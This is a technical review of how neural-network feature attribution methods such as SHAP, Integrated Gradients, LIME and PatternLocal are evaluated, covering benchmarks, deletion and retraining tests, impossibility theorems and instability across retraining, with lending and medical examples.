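Clark and colleagues scored 16 attribution methods mainly on what share of the attribution falls on the shapes and how far the attribution would have to move across the image to match them. Most methods did worse on images with smoothed noise. In the last two tasks, a simple edge-detection filter that doesn't use the network beat nearly all the methods on such images. Results varied too much between tasks and network designs for any method to count as the best.

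The edge filter succeeds because it finds sharp outlines, and on a smooth background only the shapes have them. It doesn't use the network, so it can't be faithful to the network except by accident, and a test on which it can score best must be measuring something other than faithfulness. The comparison between backgrounds is also flawed, because the strength of the shapes changed along with the noise in three of the four tasks.

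### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted the covariance approach to single cases in nonlinear networks. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear model fitted around the case, for example by LIME. Instead of reporting that model's coefficients w, it takes the training data, gives more weight to cases near the one being explained, and calculates

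aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, w·x) / Var(w·x)

where w·x is the linear model's output. With equal weights, this turns the coefficients (1, −1) from the suppressor example into (1, 0).

Gjølbye and colleagues also conclude from a nonlinear example that PatternLocal gives the suppressor exactly zero for any weighting that depends only on distance. This is too strong, because their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and giving nearby cases more weight changes the covariances. In the example above, if y and e are normal with variances of 1, and the weights fall off as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the case, PatternLocal gives (2/3, −1/3). As the weighting narrows further, the result approaches (1/2, −1/2), which gives the suppressor as much importance as x₁, as the original coefficients do. The method therefore has to trade off removing suppressors against describing the particular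 case.

The tests of PatternLocal used XAI-TRIS images and dense networks with hidden layers of 128, 64, 32 and 16 units and an accuracy of at least 90%. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the two-shape task and on moved and rotated shapes with independent noise. When the shapes were moved and the noise was smoothed, it still beat the other attribution methods but matched or did worse than the edge filters.

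Another experiment fixed the strength of the shapes and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. All the methods except PatternLocal became less accurate. This is better evidence than the original comparison that suppressors cause the errors, because only the noise changed.

The size of PatternLocal's advantage is harder to judge, because Gjølbye and colleagues chose each method's settings by comparing its attributions with the known answers on separate validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune and LIME had one, while DeepLIFT and several others had none. This kind of tuning isn't possible on real data, where the answers are unknown. PatternLocal also did worse than Integrated Gradients at locating artificial lesions in brain scans, a test that used a convolutional network. PatternLocal had the best distance score there only when the comparison was limited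 to the regions each method rated highest.

### Is it wrong to credit a suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues count it as an error when a method gives a non-zero contribution to an input that has no statistical association with the target. They list SHAP, LIME, LRP, Integrated Gradients and several other methods that don't rule this out. In their view, people who look for the causes of a disease, check a model against expert knowledge or choose a treatment need a method that does. A doctor who sees a large contribution for age could otherwise wrongly conclude that the disease depends on age.

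Others reply that the network does use the suppressor, so an explanation of the network should include it. In the example, replacing x₂ with its average of zero changes the output from 2 to 7. Haufe and colleagues consider it a fault of such tests that they favor crediting the suppressor. They also question what "using" an input means, because across the data the output x₁ − x₂ is statistically independent of x₂.

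Wilming and colleagues distinguish between inputs that influence a model's decision and inputs that are statistically related to the target. The two sides are answering different questions:

| Question | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does the network's output depend on? | Yes | Yes |
| Which inputs are related to the target? | Yes | No |

The first question is the right one for explaining a network, and a contribution of −5 for x₂ is faithful. If a hospital stopped recording x₂ because an explanation gave it a contribution of zero, the network's predictions would become much worse. Someone investigating the disease itself is asking the second question, and can answer it without a network by testing each input's association with the target in the data.

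Association with the target is also too narrow to be a general test of importance. In the two-shape task of XAI-TRIS, the class depends on whether the shapes have equal or opposite signs. Each shape is positive half the time in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Applied strictly, the criterion would reject every pixel, including the ones the benchmark counts as correct.

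Haufe and colleagues make a stronger case when they warn against inferring an input's purpose from its contribution. In their hiring example, a model gives weight to a protected attribute, such as sex. The model may use the attribute to remove its influence from another input, but an auditor might take the weight as proof of discrimination. Suppose x₁ is a test score that overstates the ability of one group by e, and x₂ records that bias. The network's output, x₁ − x₂, is then the applicant's actual ability. If the auditor had x₂ removed, the network would be left with the biased score.

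## Tests on real datasets

With real data, researchers have no known rule to compare an attribution with, so they test attributions indirectly. They alter the inputs, the training data or the network's weights and check whether the results fit the attribution, or they check whether several methods agree.

### Deleting inputs in order

Deletion removes a case's inputs one at a time, starting with the largest contribution, by setting each to its reference value. The output should fall early if the attribution has found the inputs that matter. A common score is the area under the curve of outputs, so lower is better. For the example network at (2, 1), with zeros as the reference:

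| Removed first | Output at start | After one removal | After both | Area (average over steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| x₂ | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3.25 |

Removing x₁ first gives the better score. But deletion uses only the order of the contributions, so the pairs (6, 1), (4.67, 0.33) and (4.5, 0.5) all score 1.25, and so does (100, −95). The score therefore doesn't measure whether a method divides the interaction sensibly.

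The main objection to deletion is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. Suppose x₁ is a borrower's total debt and x₂ is the part that is overdue, so x₂ is never larger than x₁. A second network that computes f + 10·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) then gives every possible borrower the same output as f. But deleting x₁ first produces an impossible borrower, with overdue debt but no total debt, for whom the second network outputs 10. The outputs are then 5, 10 and 0, with an area of 6.25, so removing x₂ first now scores better, and this impossible input has reversed deletion's ranking of x₁ and x₂.

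Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their image network classified 76.68% of test photos correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed to classify the photos remained, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such photos.

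### Removing inputs and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), the test that Katakam used on income and credit card data. It works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test case.
2. In each case, replace a fixed share of the inputs, those with the highest contributions, with their averages.
3. Train new networks from random starting weights on the altered training data, and measure their accuracy on the altered test data.
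4. Repeat for larger shares, and compare the results with those of removing inputs at random.

The procedure was first tested on artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of them informative. The test used the worst possible ranking, which removes the informative inputs last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even while only uninformative inputs were being removed, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative inputs were gone.

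They then applied ROAR to three sets of photos, training five networks for each method and share of pixels removed. The table gives the accuracy on two of these sets after removing 90% of the pixels. Removing pixels according to a good ranking should lower accuracy more than removing them at random.

| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet (objects) | Food 101 (dishes) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 84.54% |
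| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 15.69% |

Guided Backprop computes the gradient but discards negative slopes at each ReLU during the backward pass. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both compute gradients for several noisy copies of the photo. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

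Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than random removal, partly because of how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. They kept the signs of the contributions, so a pixel with a large negative contribution counted as one of the least important. When they squared the contributions before ranking, all three methods did slightly better than random removal.

Some of the two successful methods' advantage may also come from the test itself. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels scattered over the photo. A retrained network can probably fill in scattered gaps from the neighboring pixels, but not a missing object. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR toward blurry attributions, which would fit this explanation.

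A more basic problem is that retraining replaces the network we wanted to explain. In the earlier example, the network computes f = x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. The faithful attribution ranks x₁ first. But if we remove either input and retrain, the new network learns to use the other and loses no accuracy, so ROAR gives the faithful ranking and its opposite the same score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone. They recommend removing several shares of the inputs and looking for a sudden drop, but in this example the drop comes only when both inputs are gone, regardless of which was removed first.

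If the original network overlooked an informative variable, a method that wrongly ranks this variable first will still score well on ROAR, because removing it deprives the new networks of useful information. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly notes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, whereas deletion tests the method on one particular network. ROAR is therefore useful to someone choosing which variables to collect, but not to an applicant who wants to know why a particular network rejected their loan.

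The choice of inputs to remove can also reveal an example's class. Suppose a method ranks income first for every rejected applicant and debt first for every approved one. After the replacement, every rejected applicant has exactly average income and every approved applicant has exactly average debt. A new network can learn to separate the two groups using only these averages, so its accuracy stays high even though the replacement removed each applicant's most important input.

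### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests a weaker requirement, that an attribution should change if the network does. The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the new attributions with the original. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a network to memorize them. This network fits more than 95% of its training data but does no better than chance on new cases. If its attributions look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, they can't be explaining what the correctly trained network learned about the labels.

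The tests covered convolutional networks and a dense network that classified 98.7% of handwritten digits correctly. Gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's attributions by GradCAM's, failed because their attributions hardly changed however many layers had random weights. In a network that estimates bone age from X-rays, the Guided Backprop heatmaps for one X-ray were virtually indistinguishable whether the weights were trained or completely random.

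For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between the signed attributions before and after randomization dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When the signs were ignored, the attributions stayed similar and the outline of the object was still visible. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. If a picture has a background of zeros, every background pixel gets a contribution of zero whatever the weights are, so even a random network produces a heatmap in the shape of the digit. Heatmaps that show only the size of each contribution are therefore easy to mistake for evidence about the network.

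Passing the test is weak evidence, because an attribution can depend on the weights and still be wrong. A formula that used the weights to generate arbitrary numbers would pass. Plain gradients pass too, although they assign zero to an input whose effect has saturated.

Later work also questions whether failing the test means much. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognize the digit and another the shape. The heatmaps highlighted whichever object determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided Backprop passed. When a photo has one main object, a method may highlight it for both a trained and a random network because there is little else to highlight. The outcome of the original test therefore depends partly on the pictures. According to *Investigating sanity checks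 for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), it also depends on how the random weights are chosen.

Guided Backprop still seems a poor choice for explaining a dense network because it discards the negative slopes that show how one input offsets another. But this objection follows from the method's formula, and the randomization test adds less support than it first appeared to.

### Do the methods agree?

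Methods can be compared with each other without altering anything. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first asked 25 data scientists what they would call a disagreement. Most mentioned different top variables, a different order or different signs. Almost none compared the numbers, because methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned the answers into six measures, including the share of top variables that two methods have in common and the rank correlation over all variables.

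They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on several models, including a dense network with hidden layers of 50 to 100 units. They trained this network on two tabular datasets. COMPAS describes 4,937 criminal defendants with seven variables, and the network predicts whether a commercial risk score rates them as likely to reoffend. German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants with 20 variables.

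For the dense network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning the two methods ranked the input variables in partly reversed order. The methods sometimes disagreed more on German Credit. Their disagreement was similar or stronger for the dense network compared with logistic regression.

Some of the measures make the methods look more consistent than they are. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared each method's top five variables out of seven. Any two sets of five must share at least three variables, and two random sets share 71% on average. Krishna and colleagues count anything below 75% as a real disagreement, so two methods could come close to that threshold by chance. On German Credit, the dense network's accuracy was 70%, about what it would get by calling every applicant a good risk, so the methods may have been explaining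 a network that had learned very little.

The formulas predict the pattern of agreement. Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. These two groups consistently disagreed with each other. The first measures sensitivities and the second measures contributions, so much of the "disagreement problem" may come from comparing methods that measure different quantities.

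Agreement between methods isn't evidence that they're correct either, because they can all make the same mistake. In the heart attack example, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule all assign zero to both symptoms that cancel each other out, so a doctor who consulted all three would still be misled.

Developers can also train a network so that explanation methods agree on it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds consensus between methods to the training objective, which lets a developer control how much the methods disagree. This changes the network but not the methods. It might help if the network becomes simpler, since most methods coincide on a linear model once they share a reference. But if a developer has trained a network to make two methods agree, their agreement no longer counts as independent confirmation.

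People tend to choose between explanations by reputation or by what looks right. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements involving it, compared with 7.0% for gradient times input. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third whether the explanation matched their intuition. One participant noted that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race. If the network did rely on these, that explanation would be the most useful one, even if it looked implausible.

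### Recent comparisons on tabular data

The most extensive recent comparison on tabular data covers 32 datasets, but no neural networks. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, explained logistic regression and two kinds of tree models with LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which is occlusion with averages as the reference. They scored the explanations by deletion and by a second measure, the correlation between the contributions and the changes in output from altering the inputs. These are the average scores for the largest group of models, on cases that all the models classified correctly:

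| Score | LIME | KernelSHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Correlation (higher is better) | 0.196 | 0.450 | 0.905 |

The methods perform almost equally well on deletion, while occlusion does far better than the others on the correlation. But occlusion computes each contribution by removing an input and recording the change, which is almost the same operation used to calculate the correlation. Pereira and colleagues recognize this and consider deletion the fairer comparison. The other two methods may also have done worse because they used only 200 altered copies of each case, even though one dataset had 1,776 inputs.

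*DeepFaith* (2025) includes a dense network and compares methods by their average rank on ten faithfulness scores. Among seven standard methods, DeepLIFT came first with an average rank of 2.3 and LIME second with 2.7, while Integrated Gradients had 5.2. The scores behind these ranks differ only slightly. For example, the seven deletion scores all lie between 0.478 and 0.496.

The paper's own method, also called DeepFaith, had the best average rank, 1.8. Its training directly optimizes a correlation between contributions and changes in the output, and it reached 0.961 on the score that measures this correlation, while none of the seven standard methods exceeded 0.186. Its deletion score, which is also supposed to measure faithfulness, was 0.551, worse than those of all seven.

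LIME did worse in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which turns explanations into predictors and measures how much of the model they capture. On real tabular datasets, SHAP came first, followed by two methods that plot how predictions change with one variable, and LIME came last. SHAP's lead was 0.085 and 0.096 over the two plotting methods and 0.258 over LIME. One way the paper builds a predictor is to add up the contributions, which probably favors SHAP because its contributions are designed to sum to the model's output.

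Studies disagree even on which methods are most stable. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found LIME and SHAP much less stable than DeepLIFT on a neural network for tabular data, so it excluded them from its main analysis. Pereira and colleagues, using different models and a different measure, found that LIME was generally the most stable of their three methods and KernelSHAP the least.

No method ranks first in all of these comparisons, and the ranking depends heavily on the score used. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* examines how the scores themselves disagree on tabular classification tasks. A developer who picks a method because it did best on a benchmark may therefore be picking the one whose formula most resembles the benchmark's. Katakam, who also found no method that was best everywhere, suggests that automated machine-learning tools should let users choose the attribution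 method and show them how it performed, instead of fixing one by convention.

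## What contributions say about changed inputs

People who read an attribution usually want to know what the network would output if an input changed. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a group of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, inferring this from the contributions can be no better than guessing. For example, a positive contribution for income does not guarantee that more income would raise the score.

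### One contribution, any slope

Take a single input t, with a reference of 0 and a case of 1, and compare two functions:

f(t) = t

g(t) = 4·ReLU(t) − 6·ReLU(t − 0.5)

Both f and g output 0 at the reference and 1 at the case, so any complete method gives t a contribution of 1 in both. But g rises to 2 at t = 0.5 and then falls, with a slope of −2 at t = 1, where f has a slope of +1. Raising t from 1 to 1.1 therefore raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.8.

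No other way of interpreting the contribution can help, because someone who sees only the case, the output and the contribution sees the same thing for both functions. Suppose this person answers "the output will rise" with probability p. They are right with probability p for f and 1 − p for g, so their average accuracy over the two functions is 1/2 whatever p is, the same as flipping a coin.

The size of the contribution doesn't indicate the slope either. For any number s, the function (2 − s)·ReLU(t) − 2(1 − s)·ReLU(t − 0.5) has a contribution of 1 and a slope of s at the case, so a contribution of 1 can occur with a slope of 1,000, −1,000 or 0.

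With several inputs, completeness fixes only the total, so the way a method divides that total could in principle reveal the slopes, but linearity rules this out. In this theorem, linearity requires that for an additive function, u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ), each input gets the contribution it would get if the method ran on that input's own part alone. By completeness, that contribution is uⱼ(xⱼ) minus the value of uⱼ at the reference. It depends on uⱼ at only two points, so we can change uⱼ anywhere else without affecting it. For example, at (1, 1), x₁ + x₂ and g(x₁) + x₂ both output 2, with contributions of 1 and 1, but raising x₁ by 0.1 changes the outputs to 2.1 and 1.8.

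One of the theorem's two main conditions is that the class of possible models must include functions that behave differently near the case and compensate for the difference elsewhere. Two hidden ReLU units were enough for g, so dense networks of ordinary size easily meet this condition. Linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere.

The other condition is that the reference lies outside the range of changes we are asking about. If SHAP compares the case with a dataset, some of the data must lie outside that range. With a reference of 0.9 instead of 0, the contributions in the first example would be 0.1 for f and −0.2 for g, which correctly show the two directions.

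SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what we can infer from methods that have these properties. Some later papers report the theorem differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", and Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

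*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method for scoring the parts of a language model and shows that its scores are neither complete nor linear. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing that the method computes, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. The theorem doesn't apply to such a method, but this alone is no evidence that its scores predict the effects of changes, because random numbers aren't complete or linear either.

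The function g may look contrived, but the example network does the same thing at (0.7, 0.5). These are its outputs when x₁ stays at 0.7:

| x₂ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

With zeros as the reference, the contribution of x₂ is −0.05 by Shapley values and −0.33 by Integrated Gradients. Someone who wanted a higher output might therefore lower x₂. Setting x₂ to zero would raise the output from 0.6 to 0.7, but small changes move the output in the same direction as x₂, so lowering x₂ to 0.4 would reduce the output to 0.5.

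### Which input should a person change?

A rejected loan applicant who wants a different decision needs to know which input to change and in which direction. If all we know about the lender's model is that it is a dense network, the theorem implies that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't reliably give even the direction.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often attributions point to a useful input. They used three public lending datasets and trained logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost (a program that builds many decision trees in sequence), but no neural networks. For each rejected applicant, they listed the four inputs with the highest scores. They then checked whether changing any one of the four, within the limits of what is possible, would win approval. The percentages are shares of all rejected applicants:

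| Dataset | Model | Some single change would work | SHAP listed such an input | LIME listed such an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | Logistic regression | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| | XGBoost | 25.3% | 17.7% | 6.8% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| | XGBoost | 68.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |
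| | XGBoost | 76.0% | 56.7% | 58.2% |

The third column shows the highest share that any list could achieve. Among applicants who had a useful input, SHAP found one for about three quarters of them in the last dataset and for almost none of them in German Credit. Part of the reason for the German Credit result is that applicants can change only 9 of the 36 inputs, and SHAP's formula doesn't account for this. When Cheon and colleagues excluded the unchangeable inputs before picking the top four, SHAP's share for logistic regression rose from 0% to 34.9%, still less than half of what was possible.

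The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, so it can't explain the failures with logistic regression. In a linear model, dividing a contribution by the input's difference from its reference gives the exact slope. The division is necessary because an applicant with less debt than average may get a positive contribution from debt, which doesn't mean that more debt would help. But the applicant can't learn from the slope how far the score is from the approval threshold, or whether the input can change enough for the score to reach it.

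With XGBoost, the change needed for approval can also be in a surprising direction. One applicant was using 99% of the available credit. The model would have approved this person at any level below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%, so cutting the figure to 66% would have worked, but cutting it to 55% would not. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100 and, with all other inputs unchanged, would have been approved only by earning at least 581 less.

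### Does the network use an input that it shouldn't?

A contribution of zero doesn't prove that a network ignores an input, so a developer can't rely on one to confirm that a lending network ignores an applicant's postcode. For example, with 0 as the reference, the function 2·ReLU(t) − 4·ReLU(t − 0.5) gives t a contribution of zero at t = 1, although its slope there is −2. Conversely, because of saturation, an input may have a large contribution even though small changes in it have no effect.

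A function can depend on an input even if that input's SHAP value is zero everywhere in the data. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct such a function in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. Many scientists average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset and drop the inputs with the smallest averages, which can remove an input that the function depends on.

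A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose the data consist of four equally common cases, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the model computes x₁·(1 − 4x₂²). The output equals x₁ in all four cases, yet SHAP with independent drawing gives x₁ a contribution of zero in each and assigns the whole output to x₂.

At (1, 0), for instance, SHAP calculates the effect of x₁ in two orders. If x₁ comes first, SHAP fills in x₂ at random. Half the time x₂ is 0 and the output is 1, and half the time it is 1 or −1 and the output is −3. The average is −1, which is 1 below the average output of 0. If x₁ comes second, it raises the output from 0 to 1. The two changes cancel, but only because of the model's outputs at combinations such as (1, 1), which never occur in the data.

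Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data independently before computing SHAP values, so that such combinations appear among the cases. In the example, x₁ gets a contribution of −2 at (1, 1). They prove that an input's SHAP values are zero for all the combinations that shuffling can produce if and only if the model doesn't depend on that input anywhere among them. A related guarantee applies when an input's SHAP values are small on average, and it holds for KernelSHAP even if its estimates of the true values are poor.

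This seems a sound check for a developer who wants to verify that a network doesn't use an input. But it can raise false alarms, since a network may depend on the postcode only for combinations of input values that no real applicant has.

### Is the worst case typical?

The theorem concerns the worst functions in a rich class, and training may not produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues also have an average-case result, in which the contribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. A coin flip would be wrong half the time, so this result does not rule out that contributions are of some use.

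Experiments with trained models are needed to show how useful contributions are in practice. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* includes tests on eight datasets, covering two practical questions, which inputs a person could change to get a different result and which inputs a model shouldn't be using. The results are ROC curves, which plot the share of correct detections against the share of false alarms as the cut-off for a "large" contribution varies. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and the curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients often stayed close to it. The paper doesn't summarize the curves as scores, so it gives no single figure for how much better each method was than guessing.

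There is some evidence that contributions computed for a single case help predict whether changing an input will raise or lower the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined 100 sentences, using as inputs the features that sparse autoencoders find inside a model. SHAP values for the individual sentence were better than SHAP values averaged over many sentences at predicting the direction of the effect when a feature was switched off. They were also better at ranking features by importance, but only the advantage in predicting direction remained when the comparison was limited to active features. However, switching a feature off is close to returning it to a reference value of zero, and contributions are designed for comparisons with a reference, so the result provides little evidence about small changes.

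The gradient is the natural tool for those, and the theorem does not rule it out. At t = 1, it correctly gives +1 for f and −2 for g. But it is guaranteed to be correct only for infinitesimal changes, and real changes in income are larger.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, studied what explanations reveal about other inputs. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could output on a random sample of other inputs, beyond what the prediction itself already reveals. Whether it does so depends on what the recipient knows about the model beforehand:

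| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with limited slopes | A function with limited slopes that also change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |

The gradient fails in the first row because a function can bend immediately beside the case. If the slope can change by at most β per unit of input, however, a slope of s > 0 at the case guarantees that the output rises for every increase in the input smaller than 2s/β. With s = 1 and β = 10, this holds for increases smaller than 0.2.

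Collecting more explanations doesn't help with the rich classes, because a sufficiently flexible function can match any finite number of them and still behave in any way on other inputs. This is consistent with the result about shuffled columns, because that result concerns SHAP values over all possible combinations. Günther and colleagues also ask what a user can rule out with certainty, and leave high-probability arguments to later work.

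Günther and colleagues' results are less discouraging for a dense network whose weights we have, because it isn't an arbitrary function and we can calculate where its slopes change. At (0.7, 0.5), the example network's slopes hold exactly for any change shorter than about 0.14, the distance to the nearest border of the linear region. A reader who is given this distance along with a slope knows exactly how the output responds to nearby inputs. This fits their advice to add information about the model's complexity or stability to an explanation. They stress that being informative is a minimum requirement, and that an informative explanation may still be of no practical use.

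### Running the network on the changed input

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model on changed inputs and looking at the outputs. A user learns more about the effect of changing x₂ from the five outputs in the table for (0.7, 0.5) than from either contribution.

If only one input variable changes, attribution methods add no information beyond the network's outputs before and after the change. We could use the changed input as the reference, but the variable's contribution would then equal the difference between the two outputs, which we can get by running the network twice.

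Answering broader questions, such as how the output responds to many possible changes in each input, takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues' method takes about 20,000 runs for 10 inputs. For a network the size of Katakam's, that is about 2.2 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds, but for a large language model, 20,000 runs to explain one answer would be expensive. Computing exact Shapley values for 10 inputs, with absent inputs filled in from 100 cases, would take 102,400 runs.

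Cheon and colleagues query the model directly to advise applicants. Their responsiveness score for an input is the share of its possible changes that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1, while age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

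For inputs with too many possible values to list, Cheon and colleagues try 500 at random. If more than 1% of the values would work, the chance that all 500 fail is below 1%.

Changing inputs one at a time requires few model runs, but some rejected applicants can get approved only by changing two or more inputs together. With logistic regression on the home-equity data, this was true of 36.8% of rejected applicants, and another 22.2% couldn't get approved at all. Trying every combination of 10 values for each of 20 inputs would take 10²⁰ runs, so a search over joint changes can test only some of the combinations.

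Someone also has to specify which changes are possible and what else they would alter. Cheon and colleagues wrote such rules for each dataset. One rule, for example, was that an applicant who gains years of account history also gets older.

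## Explanations that change when the model is retrained or the input shifts

Input contributions that correctly describe a network may no longer be correct after it is retrained. Developers retrain deployed networks as new data arrive, usually from new random starting weights. The new network may be just as accurate as the old one, but the order of its inputs by contribution may be different.

### Two near-copies of one variable

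Suppose a lender records income twice, from payslips (x₁) and from bank statements (x₂). Both are scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The target is the average of the two plus noise with a variance of 0.25. Now consider models that divide a total weight of 1 between the two inputs:

f = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

For an applicant at (1, 1), with the average applicant as the reference:

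| w | Mean squared error | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2532 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2532 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The models in the top and bottom rows are equally accurate and only about 1% worse than the best one, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders. These models have no interactions, so Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP with independent drawing all give the contributions in the table. If the inputs are normally distributed, SHAP with conditional drawing narrows the top row to 0.504 and 0.496 but keeps the same order. With uncorrelated inputs, a w of 0.9 would raise the error to 0.57, so training would almost certainly correct it.

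The starting weights can determine which of these models we get. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. If x₂ were an exact copy of x₁, both weights would always get the same adjustment, so the difference between them would never change. Starting weights of 0.5 and −0.1 add up to 0.4, so each rises by 0.3 to bring the sum to 1, which gives 0.8 and 0.2. Starting from −0.1 and 0.5 gives 0.2 and 0.8. In a dense network, the weights from two exact copies into each hidden unit also keep their starting difference. With a correlation of 0.99, the linear model's weights move toward equality, but 199 times more slowly than their sum approaches 1, and training may stop long before they become equal.

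In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, including dense networks on three tabular datasets. They varied the starting weights, the order of the training data and the dropout one at a time, and compared attributions only where two networks predicted the same class. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights generally led to the least agreement about the top inputs.

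Fixing the random seed makes a training run repeatable, but explanations may still change when the training data do. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports inconsistent attributions among closely related deep networks, such as those whose training data differ by one example.

### No single ranking can match every network

Caraker and colleagues prove a theorem about global rankings, which order inputs by a measure such as their average absolute SHAP value. They define three properties that a ranking might have:

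- **Faithful:** it puts one input above another whenever the network gives that input more importance.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every network that training could produce.
- **Complete:** it ranks every pair of inputs, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with contributions adding up to the output.)

The theorem assumes that, for any two inputs in a correlated group, each is more important than the other in some network. No ranking can then be complete, stable and faithful all at once. A complete ranking must put one input ahead of the other, say x₁ ahead of x₂, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every network. But x₂ is more important in some network, so the ranking is not faithful to that network.

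Caraker and colleagues verified this proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The proof assumes nothing about how the models work, but it adds little to its premise, since one fixed ranking can't match two networks whose rankings differ. In an appendix, they call the result "trivially impossible" to avoid once the ranking has to be constant.

Caraker and colleagues give a good argument that networks can disagree about which of two inputs matters more when the inputs are symmetric. If swapping the two columns of data leaves their statistical relationships unchanged, swapping the corresponding weights turns any network into an equally accurate one with the opposite ranking. This applies to dense networks because they treat all inputs alike before training.

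However, correlated inputs aren't always symmetric. In data from the loan company Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three pairs of inputs with correlations of 0.50 to 0.86. One input in each pair was clearly more important, and no pair changed order when they retrained the model. Their main claim, that no ranking can have all three properties when inputs are collinear, is therefore too broad. The symmetry argument doesn't require correlation either, since two independent inputs with equal effects can also swap ranks. Correlation matters because it lets the weights change a lot with almost no loss of accuracy, as in the income example.

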